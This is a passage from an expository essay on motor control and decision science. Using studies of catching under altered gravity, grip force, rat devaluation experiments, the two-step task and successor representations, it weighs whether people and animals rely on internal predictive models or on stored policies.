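Aguado and López-Moliner carried out that test in 2025 with people running to catch virtual footballs. They tested 12 people but excluded one whose eye-tracking data were too noisy. Each ball started 40 metres away and came down 3.15 to 3.85 seconds later, three metres in front of, behind or to the side of the runner's starting point. Gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger, and the ball was normal in size, 10% smaller or 10% larger. Everyone first threw a real football with the experimenter to get used to its size, and then did 900 trials. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of each flight, and the runner had to keep heading for the landing place and press a button when the ball would have come back down to eye height.

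Their model of the runner predicts the landing from what the eye can measure, together with the ball's true size and the strength of gravity. A ball of diameter s that spans a small angle θ is at a distance s/θ. Multiplying this by the rate γ̇ at which its elevation angle rises gives its upward speed at launch. Since a ball with upward speed v stays up for 2v/g seconds, the flight will last

T = 2sγ̇/(gθ).

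A football 22 cm across spans 0.0055 radians at 40 metres. If its elevation angle initially rises at 0.43 radians a second, it will be in the air for 3.5 seconds. The model also estimates where the ball will land and sets the runner's speed to get there in the time left. It repeats these estimates as the ball and runner move.

If gravity is 10% stronger than the runner thinks, the formula gives 3.85 seconds for a flight that lasts 3.5. The ball approaches at about 11.4 m/s, so the runner will at first expect it to land four metres too far back. A runner who predicts the landing point should therefore drift away from the ball under strong gravity, whether the ball is going to land in front of them or behind.

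The optical rule should have a different effect. For flights of the same length, stronger gravity increases the optical acceleration seen by someone in the wrong place. A runner who responds to this acceleration should run in harder for a short ball and run back harder for a long one.

People drifted away from the ball under strong gravity, as the predictive model implied. Their paths curved outward more when they ran forwards and less when they ran back. The simulated optical rule did not reproduce this pattern, even after Aguado and López-Moliner let more of its parameters vary between gravities. The predictive model also fitted the runners' speeds a little better, explaining about 98% of the variation in sideways speed, against 94% for the optical rule. People slowed their sideways movement after about 1.5 seconds, which the simulated rule did not reproduce.

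The model fitted best when its value for gravity was a mixture of Earth's value and the one in the simulation:

g used = 0.192 × Earth's g + 0.808 × simulated g.

This bias is small. When gravity is 10% too strong, the initial estimate of the flight time is less than 2% too long, about 0.06 seconds. People were mostly responding to the gravity they saw. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the ball's changing angles could reveal how strong gravity is.

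Fitting the button presses required a weight of about 0.5, rather than 0.192. The ball was out of sight when people made this judgement, so they may have relied more on what they remembered about falling balls. Similarly, the ball's size had little or no effect on the paths, but people pressed too early for large balls and too late for small ones, as they would if they partly assumed the ball was the size of a normal football.

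There are several reasons for caution. The weight on Earth gravity is an extra parameter chosen to fit the data, although the optical rule did not fit the data well even when it was given extra parameters. People received no feedback, so they could not learn to correct their errors as a real fielder would. The predictor also updates continually from the ball's image, so it has much in common with the online controllers it is meant to replace. With normal gravity, the two models predict almost identical paths.

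The weak, normal and strong gravities averaged out at Earth's, so a runner biased towards Earth's gravity would behave the same as one biased towards the average ball in the experiment. A person who had never felt gravity could acquire a bias towards the average in a few dozen trials. Repeating the experiment with every gravity stronger than Earth's would distinguish the two biases, because a bias towards Earth's gravity would then distort every path in the same direction.

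Either bias would still count against the idea that runners use only the present image, but neither requires the brain to simulate the flight. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating the stored value as a description of what limits people's performance rather than something the visual system represents. In the terms used earlier, they have good evidence for an as-if model that includes gravity.

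### Dragonflies that look ahead

Measuring more than an animal's path can help, as studies of dragonflies show. Zhao and Warren list dragonflies among the animals that approach a moving target on a constant bearing, which is what an online rule would produce. In 2015, Mischiati and colleagues measured dragonflies' head and body movements separately and found evidence of prediction.

A dragonfly turns its head to keep its prey in view. The prey's image can slip across the eye because the prey moves or because the dragonfly's own body turns. Mischiati and colleagues found that the head movements anticipated both effects. Head movements that only responded to the slip would lag behind it by the time the visual system takes to respond. The researchers concluded that internal models direct most of the steering, and that the dragonfly uses vision to react when the prey does something unexpected.

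The timing of the head movements is better evidence of internal models than the flight path, because online feedback could not produce them soon enough. The models may be very simple, though. To allow for steady drift, the dragonfly could keep turning its head at its current speed. To cancel its own turns, it could send the neck a reversed copy of its steering command. That copy must be scaled to the way the body turns, so the second method contains some information about the body, but it need not be a model that the dragonfly can use for anything else.

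### Mixing sight and memory

Many of these results fit a hybrid view, in which animals steer by current vision when it is good and use stored regularities when it is not. Zhao describes a good example, an experiment by Owen and Warren in which people walked to intercept a target moving around a circle. After six to ten trials on the same circle, some learned to cut across it and meet the target on the far side, steering by sight at the end. When the target could follow either of two circles, they gave up the short cut and steered by sight throughout. A general model of circular motion should have worked for both circles, so they had probably learned something much narrower.

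People can rely more on memory when they cause the motion themselves. *The earlier you know, the smoother you act* (Chowdhury, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people can juggle up to five balls blindfolded. A juggler feels each throw leave the hand and knows from practice where such throws go. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* (Treviño, Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people chased a target with a cursor, hiding the target made their movements less predictive, but hiding the cursor had little effect. They could apparently keep track of the cursor more easily because they controlled it.

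The hybrid view is less convincing if it means that people switch from one method to the other. Bosco and colleagues found signs of both methods while the ball was fully visible, and gravity bent the runners' paths before the ball disappeared. Treviño and colleagues saw people shift between prediction and reaction within a single trial. People also differ from each other. In *The role of prediction and visual tracking strategies during manual interception* (Arthur, Vine and colleagues, 2024), 41 people hit virtual balls that came from one of two places. Some guessed the place and looked there in advance, while others looked between the two and saw the ball in their peripheral vision. The second group did slightly better.

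A continuous mixture makes more definite predictions. If someone combines a visual estimate with a stored value in the statistically best way, the weight on the stored value is

w = V/(V + M),

where V is the variance of the visual estimate and M is the variance of the stored one. Aguado and López-Moliner's weight of 0.192 implies that V was about 0.24 times M while people ran. A weight of 0.5 implies that V equalled M when they pressed the button. Losing sight of the ball for about a third of a second would therefore have to make the visual estimate about four times as variable. Their experiment did not measure this, but another could. An experimenter could blur the ball by degrees under altered gravity and measure how precisely people see its motion at each degree. The weight on Earth gravity should then rise gradually if people combine the two estimates, and jump at some level of blur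 if they switch.

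## Grip force that anticipates the load

Researchers who study catching have to infer people's predictions from where they run or when they press a button. They can measure prediction more directly when people move a held object, because the fingers have to squeeze hard enough for the load that the arm is about to create, and sensors in the object can record the squeeze and the movement separately.

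### How hard the fingers must press

Suppose someone holds an object of mass m between finger and thumb and accelerates it upwards at a. The load, which drags the object down along the skin, is m(g + a). If each finger presses with a force G and the coefficient of friction is f, each contact can resist at most fG before the object slides. With two contacts, the object stays in the hand as long as

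G ≥ m(g + a)/(2f).

For an object of 0.4 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.6, each finger must press with 3.3 N at rest, 4.9 N during an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², and 1.6 N during a downward acceleration of the same size. The required force therefore peaks at the start of an upward movement and at the end of a downward one, when the hand slows down.

In 1984 Johansson and Westling found that people lifting an object raise their grip force in step with the load, rather than squeezing at a constant 10 N, which would tire the hand and break an egg. *Taxonomy based analysis of force exchanges during object grasping and manipulation* summarises their finding that the two forces rise without a time lag and that grip then settles at a steady level with a safety margin. Flanagan and Wing (1993), in *Modulation of grip force with load force during point-to-point arm movements*, extended this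 to objects that people already held and were moving from place to place. The times of peak grip and peak load had a correlation above 0.96, and grip began to rise before the load did.

A reflex would come too late to stop the object slipping. *Grip forces during fast point-to-point and continuous hand movements* (Viviani and Lacquaniti, 2015) cites a delay of about 90 milliseconds for reflexes that pass through the cortex. If someone grips the 0.4 kg object 20% harder than it needs at rest and then accelerates it upwards at 5 m/s², it will slide about 12 mm down the fingers in those 90 milliseconds. When something outside the body moves the object, grip lags behind the load, so people react when they have no other information.

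### Three explanations

One explanation is that a forward model of the arm and object predicts the load from a copy of the arm's command, and the hand grips hard enough for that load. According to *The Role of Left Supplementary Motor Area in Grip Force Scaling*, researchers have studied anticipatory grip closely because they regard it as evidence for forward models in the brain.

Another explanation is a fixed linkage, in which any command to move the arm also tightens the hand by a set proportion. The remaining explanation is a learned policy, such as squeezing a milk carton with the force that worked the last few times. Either would make grip force rise early enough without computing the coming load.

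### Changing what the load depends on

In a 1997 follow-up to the 1993 study, participants moved an object attached to a motor that could make the load mainly inertial, viscous or elastic. An inertial load is proportional to acceleration, so it peaks near the start and end of a movement. A viscous load is proportional to speed and peaks in the middle, and an elastic load grows with distance. Grip force rose and fell in parallel with the load in all three cases.

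This is a problem for a linkage that simply copies the effort of the arm, because the arm also has to move its own weight. Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 1.5 kg and swings to and fro once a second against a viscous load of 10 N for every metre per second. The force that the muscles need is

1.5 × acceleration + 10 × speed,

which peaks about 0.12 seconds before the load does. A grip that followed the arm's total effort would peak too early by the same amount.

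Viviani and Lacquaniti's review of earlier work includes another result that is hard to explain by the linkage. When people jumped while holding an object, their grip still followed the load, even though their legs were producing the movement. Grip also followed the load when people used grips other than the usual one between finger and thumb, which counts against a policy tied to one hand posture.

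More recent experiments suggest that the coupling is adjustable. In *Switching in Feedforward Control of Grip Force During Tool-Mediated Interaction With Elastic Force Fields*, White, Karniel and colleagues (2018) varied the stiffness of a virtual object from trial to trial. Participants switched abruptly between two ways of timing their grip, several trials after the stiffness had crossed a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 N/m. A fixed linkage between grip and load would not produce this switch. But a single model of stiffness might be expected to change the timing gradually, so the abrupt switch fits a choice between two stored strategies at least as well as it fits a single model.

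In *Grip and manipulation forces are controlled independently in a coupled bimanual task* (Günter, Heimburger and colleagues, 2025), people used both hands to push a virtual needle through tissue and stop immediately afterwards. The team concluded that people control the force that holds the needle separately from the force that moves it. *Handy divisions* (2025) reports that grip force followed the load more closely in the right hand than in the left during regular movements, but not during irregular ones.

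The coupling between grip force and load is hard to suppress. In *Superposition of Automatic and Voluntary Aspects of Grip Force Control in Humans*, Danion (2013) had people move an object back and forth against an elastic band, so that the load peaked once per cycle, while deliberately squeezing the object twice per cycle. Their grip force contained both rhythms, so the automatic adjustment evidently continued alongside the voluntary one.

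### Loads from the other hand and from a machine

A person can also create a load with one hand and resist it with the other. In 1998 Blakemore, Goodbody and Wolpert used two robots to simulate an object that people held in one hand and pushed with the other. When the robots gave both hands the feedback that a single object would give, the holding hand anticipated the pushes precisely. When the robots gave the pushing hand different feedback, the anticipation became less precise, although the same person was still producing the load.

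A copy of the pushing hand's command alone is therefore not enough for the grip to anticipate the load. Blakemore and her colleagues proposed that the brain has several internal models and weights each by how well its context fits what the hands feel. A set of learned policies, selected by the same feedback, would also fit the result.

In *The effect of externally generated loading on predictive grip force modulation*, Witney and Wolpert (2007) sometimes had a motor pull on an object in a person's right hand, and at other times had the person pull on it with the left. After the motor had pulled on the object, people gripped harder in response to their own pulls, but they still did so early enough for the response to be predictive. People can evidently change how hard they grip and still anticipate the load.

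Feedback may also coordinate the arm and hand more quickly than a forward model could. *Long-Latency Feedback Coordinates Upper-Limb and Hand Muscles during Object Manipulation Tasks* reports that when an outside force disturbed the arm, arm and hand muscles responded together after about 60 milliseconds, in a way that depended on the target. If the hand's response had relied on a prediction from the arm's corrective command, it should have come measurably later than the arm's. This is good evidence for a shared feedback response to disturbances, but it does not explain why grip rises before a voluntary movement, when there is no disturbance to feel.

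### Learning an unfamiliar object

In 2003 Flanagan and colleagues asked people to move an object with unfamiliar dynamics along a set path. Participants learned to match their grip to the load much sooner than they learned to follow the path. The researchers interpreted this to mean that people learn a forward model faster than they learn the controller that moves the arm.

This result is hard to explain with a policy that stores a grip pattern for the intended movement. While the hand was still moving the wrong way, the load differed from what the intended path would have produced, but people's grip matched the load their actual movement created.

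That grip adapts faster than arm movement is weaker evidence for a forward model. Grip force only has to stay above a minimum, so it can be approximate, whereas the arm has to push correctly in every direction at once. Grip and arm movement may also learn from different errors. *Separate Contributions of Kinematic and Kinetic Errors to Trajectory and Grip Force Adaptation* (Danion, Diamond and Flanagan, 2013) distinguishes errors in the expected path from errors in the expected load. If grip learns mainly from load errors, it could improve faster without any forward model.

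### Up and down without weight

Gravity appears in the formula for slipping, so a change in gravity changes both how much grip people need and when they need it. The table gives the minimum grip per finger for the same 0.4 kg object moving up and down, with a peak acceleration of 5 m/s² at each end:

| Gravity | Bottom of the movement | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.9 N | 3.3 N | 1.6 N |
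| 1.8 times normal | 7.6 N | 5.9 N | 4.2 N |
| None | 1.7 N | 0 N | 1.7 N |

When a person moves a held object up and down on Earth, the load peaks once per cycle, at the bottom. In weightlessness it peaks twice, because the hand has to reverse the object's direction at both ends. Augurelle and colleagues tested whether grip force follows this change in 2003, on an aircraft that flew parabolas, with eight people, four of whom had flown parabolas before. Grip force followed the load from the first parabola, with two peaks per cycle in weightlessness. The newcomers gripped much too hard at first and relaxed over about five parabolas.

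A stored pattern with one peak per cycle would have failed immediately. Grip force linked to the arm's effort might have worked, since the arm's muscles also have to work at both ends of the movement when the arm has no weight. The newcomers' excessive grip looks like a sensible response to uncertainty, and it again shows that the strength of the grip can vary separately from its timing.

These people adjusted their timing much faster than the astronauts who caught balls as if they were still on Earth. One likely reason is that someone moving an object feels its load throughout, whereas a catcher doesn't feel the ball until it arrives. In *Grip Force Adjustments Reflect Prediction of Dynamic Consequences in Varying Gravitoinertial Fields*, White, Thonnard and colleagues (2018) similarly propose that people can adapt very quickly when several senses supply consistent information.

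However, people do not respond only to the total load. *The brain adjusts grip forces differently according to gravity and inertia* reports that grip responds differently to the two, although g and a enter the formula in the same way. A controller that only predicted the load and divided it by 2f would treat them alike.

### A margin for the unexpected

Engineers often make a structure stronger than its expected load by a fixed factor. Hadjiosif and Smith (2015), in *Flexible Control of Safety Margins for Action Based on Environmental Variability*, found that people instead set their grip margin in proportion to how much the load varies. Grip was about three times as sensitive to the load's standard deviation σ as to its average value μ, which corresponds to

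G = (μ + 3σ)/(2f).

With a friction coefficient of 0.6 and an average load of 4 N, this gives a grip force of 3.8 N when σ is 0.2 N and 5.8 N when σ is 1 N. If loads follow a normal distribution, the object would slip about once in 740 movements in either case. Grip force increased with load variability in all 11 people in the first experiment, but the force they used to move the object did not, which is strong evidence against a fixed link between the two forces.

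Hadjiosif and Smith describe the margin as depending on an internal estimate of variability, but people could get a similar result without such an estimate. Suppose someone tightens their grip by 99 units after a slip and loosens it by one unit after every safe movement. Their grip will settle at the force where they slip 1% of the time, and that force will be higher when loads are more variable. If the skin can detect a slip as it begins, they can learn this way without dropping anything.

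### Squeezing without computing a force

Pilon, De Serres and Feldman (2007), in *Threshold position control of arm movement with anticipatory increase in grip force*, argue that the nervous system sets a referent aperture instead of programming a grip force. The referent aperture is the finger opening at which the hand muscles would begin to act. The object keeps the fingers further apart than this, and the muscles pull in proportion to the difference between the two openings. For example, if an object is 3 cm wide, the referent aperture is 1 cm and the hand produces 2 N for each centimetre of difference, the grip force is 4 N. Narrowing the referent aperture to 0.5 cm raises it to 5 N.

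The load from a moving object also squashes the soft pads of the fingertips, which immediately changes the grip force in proportion to the load. This could explain much of the close match between grip force and load force for inertial, viscous and elastic loads, because the pads respond to any load.

The pads can't make grip force rise before the load, so Pilon and colleagues suppose that people have learned that objects tend to slide during arm movements, and therefore begin narrowing the referent aperture at or just before the start of a movement. Their theory removes the computed force but keeps the anticipation, which comes from something close to a learned policy. The theory also has to explain how people learn the right amount of narrowing for each object.

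*How predictive is grip force control in the complete absence of somatosensory feedback?* (Nowak, Glasauer and Hermsdörfer, 2004) describes a partial test of this question in G.L., a 54-year-old woman who had lost touch and the sense of limb position below the face more than two decades earlier. She moved an object with accelerations similar to those of three healthy people, but gripped it much harder than necessary. Her grip force also did not follow the different loads that different directions of movement produce.

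If squashed fingertips or a hard-wired linkage produced most of the pattern, it should have survived in G.L., since neither depends on sensation. Nowak and colleagues conclude that internal models need at least occasional feedback to stay accurate, but a learned policy would need feedback too. Someone who can't feel a slip also has good reason to squeeze hard throughout, which may hide any remaining prediction.

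### Fast movements with no risk of slipping

Viviani and Lacquaniti tested whether people still adjust their grip in anticipation of the load when they don't need to. Ten young men moved a frame rapidly between points 40 cm apart while squeezing it at about half their maximum strength. This grip was far stronger than they needed, and the shape of the frame made an accidental slip practically impossible.

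Their grip still rose during each movement, but often late. In one-handed movements from left to right, acceleration peaked 0.51 seconds into the cycle, while grip and deceleration both peaked at 0.67 seconds. The size of the increase did not depend on the peak acceleration. Viviani and Lacquaniti argue that a pre-planned response to the load should have come earlier.

They propose that muscles turn commands into force slowly, so one group is still pulling when the opposing group starts. The overlap stiffens the arm and tightens the hand. They simulated this with springs and a damper and reproduced the grip fairly accurately, though they describe the simulation as conceptual, not biologically plausible.

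The one-handed results are weaker evidence against prediction than this suggests. In left-to-right movements, the frame pushes into the fingers instead of dragging along them, so the formula for slipping does not apply directly. It does apply to vertical movements, where the load should peak early on the way up and late on the way down. On the way up, grip peaked at 0.55 seconds, closer to the acceleration peak at 0.50 than to the deceleration peak at 0.69. On the way down, grip and deceleration both peaked at 1.91 seconds. A person anticipating the load would produce this pattern.

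The circular movements are harder to explain by prediction. Five of the men moved the frame round a horizontal circle with both hands, which kept the size of the load roughly constant, but their grip still rose and fell once per turn. So at least some changes in grip seem to be side effects of moving. Viviani and Lacquaniti accept that expectations about an object are important when people set their grip before lifting it, and doubt only that people need further predictions while they move it.

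### What the grip command contains

When grip rises before the load, the command to the fingers must already contain information about that load, because no sensory signal from it has arrived yet. The information could take a very simple form. For vertical movements of the 0.4 kg object, a person could grip according to

G = 3.3 + 0.33 × intended acceleration,

and adjust the two numbers whenever the object began to slip. The result would be identical to computing the load from the object's mass, gravity and friction. An analyst who knew the friction could recover the mass from 0.33, so the rule is an implicit model, but nobody could run it to find out where the object would go.

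The rule would need extra terms for viscous and elastic loads, and some way to choose among them. A single prediction of the load becomes a more attractive explanation as the number of situations grows, especially since grip also follows the load when people jump or change how they hold the object. However, people can reduce the need for prediction by moving carefully. *Dynamical stability and mechanical impedance are optimized when manipulating uncertain dynamically complex objects*, a 2025 study in which participants moved a simulated cup with a ball in it, suggests that people may prefer stable movements because these make an elaborate internal model unnecessary.

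*Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults* (2026) treated the interval between peak grip and peak load as a specific measure of the cerebellum's predictions. In the study, 49 young adults, 77 older adults and 30 even older adults moved a sensor up and down between finger and thumb. The interval does measure anticipation, but it could also change because people have a different habit of squeezing or because their muscles develop force more slowly.

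## Changing the goal or the world to separate models from stored policies

Someone who grips by a well-tuned rule can be hard to tell from someone who computes the load in advance, just as the planning robot was hard to tell from its copied table until a door closed. Psychologists studying choice make changes similar to closing the door, either by making an outcome worthless or by changing which action leads to it.

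Suppose the water in the earlier maze turns bitter, and the thirsty rat tastes it in its cage. On its next run, a model-based rat predicts at the junction that the left arm leads to bitter water, so it turns right for the food. A model-free rat still has a value of 10 stored for turning left, and only turning left can lower it. If the bitter water is worth nothing and each run corrects half the error, the value falls to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25, so the rat turns left three more times before the value drops below the food's value of 2. Both rats turn right from the fourth run on, so an experimenter can only tell them apart by their first three runs.

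### Blocked paths and spoiled food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik trained rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long route to food. The short and medium routes joined before they reached the food. The rats learned to take the short route, and to take the medium one when a barrier blocked the short one near its start. Then the experimenters moved the barrier to the stretch the two routes shared. A rat that had learned only a ranking of the routes should have backed out of the short route and tried the medium one. Most of the rats took the long route instead, as they would if they knew the barrier blocked both of the others.

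In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson changed the value of a food after rats had learned to press a lever for it. The rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing the lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind, and others ill after they ate the free kind. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

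The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, a model-free rat could have learned from the spoiled pellets that pressing was no longer worthwhile. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a common version with two levers, each delivering a different flavour. After the experimenter spoils one flavour, a rat that remembers only how much reward each lever has produced should not prefer either lever.

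Akam and colleagues report that rats' newly learned actions are sensitive to devaluation, but that extensive training can make them insensitive under some conditions. The two kinds of action are also disrupted by damage to different brain regions. An overtrained rat that keeps pressing may still have the information that the lever produces the devalued food. The test shows only that this information did not control its pressing.

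### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes an outcome's value once. The task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) changes outcome values slightly on every trial, so one person provides about 200 tests.

A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30%, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and choosing one of them may win money. The chance of winning with each of these symbols drifts separately between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning.

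The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone thinks both screens are worth 0.5, chooses A, lands on blue and wins. Choosing A has just paid, so a simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue screen, say to 0.6, and works out the value of each symbol:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

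This learner should switch to B, because B is the better way to reach blue. The table gives the direction in which each kind of learner should lean on the next trial:

| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, won | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, won | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, lost | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, lost | Switch | Repeat |

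Seventeen people did 201 trials each. They knew that each symbol usually led to one of the screens, but had to learn which. As a group, they repeated a choice more often after winning, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition was the usual one, as expected if they were using a model. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods, the median weight on model-based values was 39%. Individuals varied widely, and only 10 of the 17 clearly showed the model-based pattern.

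Brain scans complicated the idea of two separate systems. Researchers had attributed a signal in the ventral striatum, deep in the forebrain, to purely model-free learning. Daw and colleagues found that the signal reflected both model-free and model-based values, and that it was more model-based in people whose choices also looked more model-based. They suggested that a planner might train a stored policy, which could later repeat the planner's choices without planning.

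### Stored rules that look like planning

Planning brings little extra reward in this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-based learner and a simple model-free one both won on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Animals are unlikely to plan if it doesn't bring more reward, so researchers who wanted to test them looked for versions that reward planning more. Akam and colleagues studied one in which common transitions happen 80% of the time and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap after each block of trials. In this version, the model-based learner won 65% of the time and the model-free one 59%.

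But the simple model-free learner now also produced the pattern in the table's last column, although its learning ignored the transitions. If pink is the good screen, choosing A, the correct choice, gives a 4% chance of a rare transition followed by a win (0.2 × 0.2), while choosing B gives a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8). So a win after a rare transition usually follows a wrong choice. The learner tends to choose wrongly when its two stored values are close together, and it is then more likely to switch on the next trial anyway. Akam and colleagues confirmed that analysts can remove this artefact by including in the analysis whether each choice was correct. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also shows that small changes in the design can make model-free learners look model-based.

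That correction does not catch a learner that uses the last trial as a cue. Its whole policy can fit in four lines:

- After a win on pink, choose A.
- After a win on blue, choose B.
- After a loss on pink, choose B.
- After a loss on blue, choose A.

Someone who follows these rules, chooses A, lands on blue and wins will switch to B, just as the planner would, even though the rules do not include where A or B leads. A learner can pick up the rules by trial and error, because wins on pink tend to come in blocks of trials when A is the better choice. An analyst can tell this learner from a planner by looking at earlier trials, since only the last trial affects the learner's choice, while a planner's choices also reflect earlier wins.

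A more elaborate mimic keeps a running estimate of which screen is good. If it starts with no preference, a win on blue raises its estimated probability that blue is the good screen to 0.8, and a second win raises it to about 0.94 (ignoring the chance that the screens have swapped). It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if pink is probably good and B if blue is. This learner represents the present state of the world but has no forward model of its actions. It won about as often as the planner, and earlier trials influenced its choices in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting each candidate to the full record of choices, which requires an analyst to have thought of the right candidates.

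The fixed rules fail when the transitions change. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally swaps the common and rare transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. The rule "After a win on pink, choose A" is then wrong until the next swap. A larger table could include a rule for each arrangement, like the robot's table for closed doors, but the animal would also need to track which arrangement applies.

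### Planners that look like habit

The test can also err in the other direction. Feher da Silva and Hare reported in 2020 that people who plan with a mistaken model of the task can look partly model-free. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their account of the work, says that they had set out to study habits, but their participants behaved in ways that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task. When they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave physical causes for the transitions, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

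One of Akam and colleagues' simulations shows how a planner could produce that evidence. Their planner kept re-estimating where each symbol led, giving most weight to the latest outcome. If A leads to blue and the planner wins, its updated model predicts that A will lead to blue again, so it chooses A. The planner is using a bad model, but it makes the same choice as a model-free learner. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines another way people could look model-free, which is by repeating whole sequences of actions. A person who stores "A, then the left-hand symbol" as a single action will repeat both steps after a win, whichever screen appears between them.

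Misunderstanding probably does not explain all the apparently model-free behaviour. When other researchers gave Feher da Silva and Hare's improved instructions to 59 people, they again found a mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour, even after excluding those who failed questions about the task. The model-free pattern was also slightly stronger when each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so that choosing it always took the same key press. We would expect this if some of the pattern came from habits of movement.

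### Storing future visits

An agent can also pass a devaluation test by storing predictions without storing the individual steps. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes the successor representation, which records how often an agent expects to visit each state if it starts from a given state and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less.

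Take a rat that walks from an entrance to a corridor and then to a pantry, where the walk ends. If each further step reduces the weight of a visit by 10%, the expected visits are:

| Starting from | Entrance | Corridor | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pantry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In general, if T holds the probabilities of each one-step transition under the present policy and γ is the discount (0.9 here), *Reward Bases* gives the table M and the values V as

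M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, V = Mr,

where I counts the present visit and r lists the reward in each state. If the pantry has food worth 10, the entrance is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the rat learns that the food is now worth only 2, the same row gives 1.62 straight away. A model-free rat would have stored only the 8.1.

Now suppose the food is still worth 10, but someone locks the door between the corridor and the pantry, then puts the rat in the corridor. The rat finds the door locked and corrects the corridor's row. The entrance's row still contains 0.81 visits to the pantry, so the rat still values the entrance at 8.1, although it can no longer reach food from there. To correct that row, it has to walk from the entrance to the corridor again. A rat that stored the separate steps could combine them at the entrance and find that they no longer lead to food.

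Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference to test people. Participants learned two sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the links between the second and third pictures, and showed participants only those pictures. Both changes reversed which starting picture was better. Participants then said which starting picture they preferred, although they had not seen where either one led since the change.

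A model-free learner should fail whether the rewards or the links change, a planner should succeed equally in both cases, and a learner with only a successor representation should succeed only when the rewards change. The 58 people in the analysis changed their preferences more after a change in rewards than after a change in links. But they changed them more after a change in links than when nothing had changed, and they also took longer to answer. Momennejad and colleagues explain this with a mixture of a successor representation and step-by-step planning.

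A second experiment, in which people chose their way through the rooms of a castle, tested whether people are simply worse at learning new links than new rewards. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a final room that people could already reach but had not been choosing. They had to learn only about the reward, but it changed the best route through the middle of the castle, so stored predictions of room visits based on the old route were wrong. People did about as badly as when the links changed, and worse than after an ordinary change in rewards.

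To pass Adams and Dickinson's devaluation test, rats needed a link from the lever to a particular food, but a successor representation, which stores expected future visits to each state, would supply that link. It also passes the usual two-step task. Tolman and Honzik's blocked maze seems a better test of step-by-step planning because the barrier changed the connections between places, but a successor representation could still produce the right choice if the rat treated the barrier as an unpleasant place. The stored visits for the short and medium routes both include the blocked stretch, so a large enough penalty there would lower the value of both, and the rat would take the long route.

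### A network that passed

Neural networks can pass the two-step task too. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries information from one step to the next, on many episodes of a modified version of the task. They used a model-free algorithm to adjust the network's connections. When they then fixed the connections, the network could still adapt within an episode through changes in its activity. The analysis that neuroscientists used for people classified its choices as model-based.

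Wang and colleagues developed this into a theory of the brain in 2018. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains their proposal that slow, model-free learning shapes the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then implements a faster learning method of its own. The result showed early on that the method used to train a network does not determine how the trained network chooses. It does not establish that the network looked ahead, because activity that tracked which screen was good, combined with a fixed rule, could have produced the same pattern.

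Passing one of these tests is evidence about what information a system uses, but only for the kind of change tested. If the first choice a system makes after an outcome is devalued reflects the new value, the system must connect the action with that outcome in some form. If it also adapts immediately when familiar states are connected in new ways, a stored value or a successor representation becomes a much less likely explanation, provided the system has had no chance to learn a rule for such changes. Failing is evidence that the system did not use an accurate model to make that choice, but it may still have an inaccurate model, or one that it uses for something else.

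### Reaching in a mirror

The last possibility is central to a dispute about movement. If a computer rotates a cursor's path relative to the hand, people gradually compensate, partly without realising it. Motor scientists have usually explained this implicit adaptation by saying that the brain learns a forward model, which predicts where the cursor will go, and uses it to plan the next reach. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, argue that errors instead adjust the policy directly. They accept that people use forward models to keep track of the body.

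Both accounts explain adaptation to a rotation, so Hadjiosif and colleagues used a mirror reversal, which sends the cursor left when the hand goes right. Suppose the target is 10° to the right. The hand goes 10° right, the cursor goes 10° left, and the error is 20°. A policy that responds to a leftward error by aiming further right by a tenth of the error sends the hand to 12° and then 14.2°. The errors grow to 22° and 24.2° because the mirror reverses the effect of a correction that would normally help.

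People's implicit adaptation goes the wrong way under a mirror, but this alone does not rule out a forward model. If the forward model can only shift all its predictions by a constant, learning a tenth of each error produces the same reaches as updating the policy directly, to 10°, 12° and 14.2°. A more flexible model could learn that moving right sends the cursor left, and then find the correct reach. Hadjiosif and colleagues therefore compared the errors expected under each account over time and across targets, and concluded that people's errors fitted direct policy updating rather than learning through a forward model.

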